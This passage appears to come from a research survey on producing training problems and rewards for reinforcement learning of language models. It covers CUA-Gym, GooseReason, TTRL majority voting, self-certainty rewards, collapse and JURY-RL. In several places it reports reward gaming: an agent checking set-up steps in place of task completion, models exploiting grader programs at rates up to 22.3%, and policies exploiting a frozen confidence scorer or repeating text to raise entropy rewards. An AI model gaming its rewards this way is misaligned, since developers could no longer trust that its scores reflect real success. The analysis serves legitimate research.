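For CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues had AI agents build each task's instruction, starting software state and reward program. In the earlier example of moving last month's invoices into a new folder, an agent called the Generator would prepare two virtual machines, one with the invoices in their original place and one with them already in the new folder. A second agent, the Discriminator, sees the task and both machines but not the Generator's code, and writes a program that scores the result from 0 to 1. The two agents revise their work until the program can tell the unfinished state from the finished one.

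Wang and colleagues hide the code because an agent that wrote both parts tended to check whether the software had gone through its own set-up steps instead of whether the task was done. But separating the agents does not guarantee a good reward. A program that only looked for the new folder would also distinguish the two machines, yet it would reward an agent that left the folder empty. A final filter therefore has language models vote on each task's quality and a strong model attempt it, to check whether the reward matches actual success.

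The result was 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation web applications. Buying that many would cost between $6.4 million and $64 million at the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of the tasks. OSWorld-Verified tests agents on desktop software, and WebArena tests them on websites that were not part of the training:

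| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | After | WebArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models learned from 3,578 successful demonstrations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified after this step, so the demonstrations alone do not explain the gain. More tasks also helped, as a run with about 12,000 reached a higher score than runs with 3,000 or 1,400 and showed no sign of levelling off. The largest runs used only one random seed each.

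The evidence that new environments matter more than extra data is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. They tested this by fine-tuning on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. Increasing the environments from 10 to 80 while keeping the total at 3,000 demonstrations helped modestly, while doubling the demonstrations across the 80 environments helped much more.

### Errors, breadth and cost

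| Method | Main sources of error | Breadth | Main cost | Role of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Goose | Faulty source text, valid distractors, guessing | Any subject with written reasoning | GPT-5 requests | Chooses the gap and writes the distractors |
| Webscale-RL | Faulty documents, mismatched wording | Very wide | GPT-4.1 requests, and a model to check responses | Writes the questions |
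| Program generators | Bugs in the program | Mathematics, algorithms, puzzles | Experts' or a model's time to write them | None, if people write them |
| Proof checkers | Misstated theorems, software bugs | Mathematics that someone can formalise | Translation and review | Often translates the problems |
| CUA-Gym | Reward programs that check too little | Office and web software | AI agents and virtual machines | Builds the tasks and demonstrates solutions |

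Program generators probably have the lowest error rate, because a well-tested program computes each answer exactly. For the other methods, the closest available measurements are often of similar systems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of programs that grade tool-using agents, in which exploit rates for 13 leading models ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. Reward programs written by AI agents could have similar loopholes.

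Errors in questions made from text should be less dangerous, because a wrong date in one document does not help the policy answer questions about the next. The exception is a pattern that the question-writing model repeats across documents. For example, if GPT-5's distractors tended to use more absolute wording than the true text, the policy could learn to reject answers with such wording on every problem.

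Price comparisons are rough. Zeng and colleagues estimate that producing DeepMath-103K, a conventional dataset, took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours, or $1.34 and 1.2 GPU-hours per problem. In equal training runs starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, problems from their 400 generators led to scores about two points higher than DeepMath-103K did. The generators can produce unlimited problems, but experts had to write and test each generator.

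### Training after the old data runs out

The strongest case for automatically produced problems comes from models that had stopped improving on their old ones. Lu and colleagues continued training two such models, either on the old ProRL mixture alone or with GooseReason added. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Further training | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
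| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Old data | +0.63 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | GooseReason added | +2.71 | +2.12 | +3.48 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Old data | −1.29 | +0.43 | −1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GooseReason added | +2.18 | +2.24 | +2.40 |

The smaller model still solved about 70% of the GooseReason problems on some attempts and failed them on others, compared with 25% of the old ones. Most of the benchmarks were not multiple-choice, so practice with the format cannot explain much of the gain. The larger model trained for longer with GooseReason (270 further steps) than on the old data (156), but the old data had already begun to make it worse in two of the three areas.

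Zeng and colleagues trained the same small model on problems from their generators, which raised its average over six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing to train on the old data added 0.49 points and took more than three times as much compute. Lu and colleagues tested the model trained on the generated problems and found large gains in mathematics but a gain of only 0.62 points in science, where many questions depend on knowledge that a program cannot easily generate.

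These results make it likely that the old problems, rather than the models' capacity, were limiting training. They do not show that automatically produced problems are as good as new ones from experts, because every comparison was with a dataset that had stopped improving the models. The models were also small and all based on Qwen.

GPT-5 was far stronger than the models trained on its questions. A developer training the strongest model available would have no stronger model to write the questions, although writing a plausible wrong step may be easier than solving the problem. Problem generators written by people don't need a stronger model, since a program can check a Sudoku solution however strong the model being trained becomes.

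## Can a model train on problems with no known answers?

A model can train for a while on problems with no known answers if the reward comes from agreement among its own answers or from its own confidence. On a small set of problems, this can work nearly as well as training with correct answers. On a large dataset, the gains tend to reverse because the model also becomes more certain of its mistakes. A modest amount of outside checking prevents much of this reversal.

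### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replace the answer key with a vote. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers each problem 64 times and the most common final answer becomes the label. If $a_i$ is the final answer of response $i$ and there are $N$ responses, the reward is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a], \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a]$$

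The rest is ordinary GRPO on 32 of the 64 responses. Each time a problem comes up, a vote among the policy's new responses sets the label again, so the label can change during training.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions without the answers, then measured accuracy on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Random rewards had raised the same model's score on this test by about 10 points, so voting may not account for the whole gain. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 69.2%. This result is more relevant to long chains of thought, since the model already reasoned at length and had 32,768 tokens per response.

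Training a model on majority-vote answers can make it more accurate than the vote itself. On AMC problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with an average accuracy more than 20 points higher than majority voting had achieved before training. On MATH-500, TTRL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as training on the true answers to the same 500 problems.

The method is less effective when the model has little relevant knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

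### When the majority is wrong

If all eight responses to a problem are wrong and the most common answer appears twice, using that answer as the label still gives six of the eight responses the correct reward of 0. More generally, when the most common answer is wrong, if a share $m$ of responses gives that answer and a share $p$ is correct, then a share $1-m-p$ of responses gets the correct reward.

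When answers are scattered, $m$ is small. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the responses, so 92% of the rewards were right even though only 37% of the labels were. A wrong response still correctly gets zero reward if it differs from a wrong label. Zuo and colleagues call these cases "lucky hits" and consider them the main reason that TTRL works on hard tests.

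The 92% accuracy is not much better than the roughly 87% that a checker would get by rejecting every response when about 13% are correct. The policy would learn nothing from such a checker. In the example with eight responses, GRPO gives the two that share an answer an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. With the true label, all eight would have earned 0 and caused no update. Six of the eight rewards are therefore right, but the only answer the update reinforces is wrong. The useful signal has to come from problems where the most common answer is right.

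Lucky hits also become rarer as the policy's answers converge. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong.

### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare. Self-certainty avoids this by rewarding the policy for being sure of each token it writes:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

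Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $\pi$ the policy, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The formula does not include the correct answer, so the method relies on the policy usually being more confident when it is right.

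Other confidence rewards use the entropy of the token distribution or the probability of the whole response.

### Why the gains run out

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all of these rewards sharpen what the model already prefers. The group includes several of TTRL's developers. Their proof for majority voting starts with the usual objective, a reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, the policy that maximises this objective has a new probability $p'$ with

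$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, repeating this step would raise an answer's probability from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. A real update covers only part of each step, but the policy still ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is correct.

The proof assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. If that were always true, TTRL could not have beaten its initial vote, so training on some problems must change the answers to others. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model became more likely to give the answer it already favoured, and its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. But when they trained it on each of six problems where the best-rewarded response was usually wrong, it learned to solve two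 other problems it had previously got wrong.

They then compared five rewards on DAPO-Math-17K: majority voting, self-certainty, two kinds of entropy, and the probability of the whole response. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat training with correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

The other rewards failed in different ways. With self-certainty, performance declined slowly, as it did with majority voting. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. The entropy rewards average over tokens instead, and the policy raised that average by repeating predictable text.

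He et al. adjusted the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained with checked answers for ten times as many steps.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the deterioration of models trained on majority-vote labels to wrong labels. Three Qwen3 models trained this way improved and then deteriorated quickly, but training remained stable when the researchers left out the problems with wrong labels. Label accuracy had also been falling before performance dropped, which suggests a loop in which wrong answers win more votes and so earn more reward. Leaving out the wrong labels requires the answer key, so it isn't a solution for problems with no known answers.

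The runs by He and colleagues show that collapse is common and that its timing depends heavily on the model, but they are not enough to support the paper's description of collapse as inevitable. By step 200, almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a stronger model that had already learned from long chains of thought, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout its run, though it might have collapsed later.

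Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which three models together lost 21.6% of problems and learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. Presumably the models became more reliable on other problems they could already solve, which offset the losses.

### Collapse as a measurement

Models with better initial judgement take longer to collapse, so He and colleagues use this time to predict which models will benefit from ordinary RLVR. They measure it by the model collapse step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are right. This happens when nearly all responses to each problem agree on a wrong answer.

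With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with correct answers, and the collapse step predicted those gains better than pass@$k$ did. The seven tests together took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training each model with correct answers.

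The correlation comes from only seven models, and their results form two clusters, with three between 14 and 22 steps and four between 112 and 195. It may therefore depend mostly on the difference between the clusters. He et al. also say that the measure needs no known answers, but they define it by comparing each reward with the true reward, so someone has to know the answers to at least a sample of problems.

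### Small sets of problems

Majority voting is much safer on a small set of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, even though the model saw each problem at least 150 times. With 512 or more, the measured reward and true accuracy diverged. Three repetitions with different random seeds reproduced the results at both 32 and 512 problems.

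Training on a small set of problems may change the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much. The KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 after training on 32 problems, and about twice that after training on 512.

In another run, they chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems still improved. The gain can't have come from the labels, so it probably came from strengthening habits the model already had, as with the random rewards that raised Qwen's scores.

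These results suggest that this kind of training suits adapting a model to a fixed set of questions, such as a test or a batch of problems that someone needs solved. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy on them and on AIME 2024, without a collapse. However, the method needs many responses per question. TTRL made 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 64 responses per problem in each pass. That is about 150,000 responses, compared with 1,920 for an ordinary majority vote with the untrained model.

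### Proving the majority answer

Developers who want to use larger datasets can use a separate system to check the majority answer. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the policy attempts each problem eight times. The separate system then translates the problem and the majority answer into Lean and tries to prove the answer correct. If it succeeds, the responses with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The system checks only one answer per problem, however many different answers the policy gives.

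When a proof fails, the answer may be wrong, the translation may be faulty, or the proof may be too hard to find. JURY-RL then uses a fallback reward. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the responses. A response outside the majority gets $\alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2$, where $z_i$ is the share of the other minority responses that agree with it and $\bar z$ is the average of these shares. A majority response gets $-c\alpha+c\alpha^2$, with $c=0.01$.

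If four responses answer A, three answer B and one answers C, the fallback rewards are −0.003 for A, +0.086 for B and −0.248 for C. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. The fallback therefore barely discourages the majority answer. It mainly favours the second most common answer, which is also unverified, over rarer ones.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on the 7,500 MATH problems. These are the average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code and general skills:

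| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof check, no reward if the proof fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof check, majority still rewarded if the proof fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training with correct answers, even though about 15% of the answers its Lean system accepted were wrong. The method in the last row rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds, which makes it the same as plain majority voting, yet it scored 7.3 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a faster collapse, but by their own description the two rewards are identical. Chance differences between runs may therefore be larger than JURY-RL's lead over majority voting, which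 was at most 2.8 points. However, the lead appeared on all three models, which is some evidence that it isn't due to chance.

### Giving some votes more weight

A proof is a demanding check, and many problems are hard to translate into Lean. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use ordinary code instead. A language model turns the calculations in each response into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the result with the response's answer. If they match, the response gets $\omega$ votes instead of one:

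$$\tilde a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a], \qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if the check succeeds}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that five responses give the same wrong answer and three give the right one, so the wrong answer wins an ordinary vote. If each response confirmed by the check counts as $\omega = 5$ votes, and the check confirms two of the correct responses and none of the others, the right answer wins by 11 votes to 5.

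Liao and colleagues tested five small Qwen and Llama models on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. Weighted votes raised the models' average scores by 1.5 to 2.9 points over TTRL. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Hard tests leave the most room for correction because the ordinary majority is wrong more often on them. Gupta and Joshi report that it was wrong on 73% of AIME 2024 problems in this study and on 26% of MATH-500 problems.

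According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the responses that passed the checks were correct. Giving those responses extra votes still helped, but discarding every response that failed made results worse. Weighted voting lets a large enough group of responses outvote a mistaken check, which a strict filter does not allow.

### Choosing which answers to buy

Experts can also supply the answers to some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues assume a budget that covers 20% of them and ask where a label would change the update most. If $A$ holds the advantages that the true label would give the responses to a problem, and $\tilde A$ those from the majority label, the value of buying the true label is

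$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

If the majority is right, $s$ is 0. If six of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other two are right, the true label reverses every advantage and $s$ is 5.7. If the majority is wrong and none of the eight responses is right, $s$ is 2.8, but the true label would only cancel the update, which discarding the problem would also do without a label. The best problems to label are therefore those where some responses are right but more of them share a wrong answer.

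Computing $s$ requires the answer that the developer has yet to buy. The researchers' method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to estimate it from signals such as the length of the responses and how the votes split. It keeps the majority labels that look most reliable, buys labels for the problems with the highest expected $s$, and drops the rest. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

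| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only (TTRL) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% bought at random, majority vote for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the highest true $s$, majority vote for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All correct | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying labels for randomly chosen problems helped almost not at all, because wrong majority labels on the other problems still led to collapse. Training on the bought labels alone worked better than adding majority labels for the other problems. CARE also beat the selection based on the true $s$, which kept the majority labels on all the remaining problems, so much of CARE's advantage must come from dropping doubtful problems.

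The 20% label budget applies to each batch, and the model went through the data twice, so up to 40% of the problems could have needed a label if the method chose different ones each time.

*DE-Venus*, a framework from Yang and colleagues, can choose, before training starts, which problems need labels. It ranks the problems by how uncertain the model seems, then gets labels for a few problems from across the ranking to find out how uncertainty relates to accuracy. It then discards the problems the model has probably mastered, uses label-free rewards for the middle group, and sends the most uncertain ones to experts.

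Its best ranking method uses attention patterns to count apparent turning points in the model's reasoning. With it, Yang and colleagues labelled 29.3% of a set of about 14,000 problems and discarded 42.1% as easy. Qwen3-4B-Base then averaged 49.5% on mathematics, compared with 49.2% after training on the full set with every label. When they kept the easy problems, it averaged 48.9%. These differences are too small to establish that fewer labels are better, but the method used less than a third of the labels.

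*DE-Venus* can also filter majority labels during training. One of its filters, GeoMin, compares the network's internal activity on unlabelled problems with its activity on correct and incorrect responses to labelled ones. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 47.9% on mathematics when trained using this filter and 10% of the labels. It averaged 46.7% when trained on all the labels, and 42.7% when trained using TTRL and no labels.

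Yang and colleagues trained a model to choose credit limits for loan applicants, using 500 labelled cases, and set its score to 100 as the baseline. Adding 1,000 unlabelled cases, with majority labels and no filter, lowered the score to 97. Adding the same cases with GeoMin raised it to 114.

### Can better rewards prevent the collapse?

Researchers who favour rewards without labels have proposed many ways to keep training stable. Some try to make the majority vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the vote to identify answers that are probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole distribution of answers, because a majority vote discards information about all but the most common one.

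Another reply is that the confidence score should change with the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer by about step 100, while a scorer updated along with the policy held up for all 150 steps. Self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere, so 150 steps are too few to answer He and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilisers with no outside signal delay the collapse but cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still calls it an obstacle that there is no formal account of when such labels are reliable.

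Tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it seem more promising to He and colleagues. They trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. The share of correct judgements dropped around step 200, as training pushed the policy to exploit its own checking, and then recovered. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. However, arithmetic is unusually easy to check, and a base model of the same size succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

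For majority voting and self-certainty, the practical defence is to stop training in time. The measured reward doesn't show when to stop, so developers need some problems with known answers to monitor the run, even if they train on none of them.
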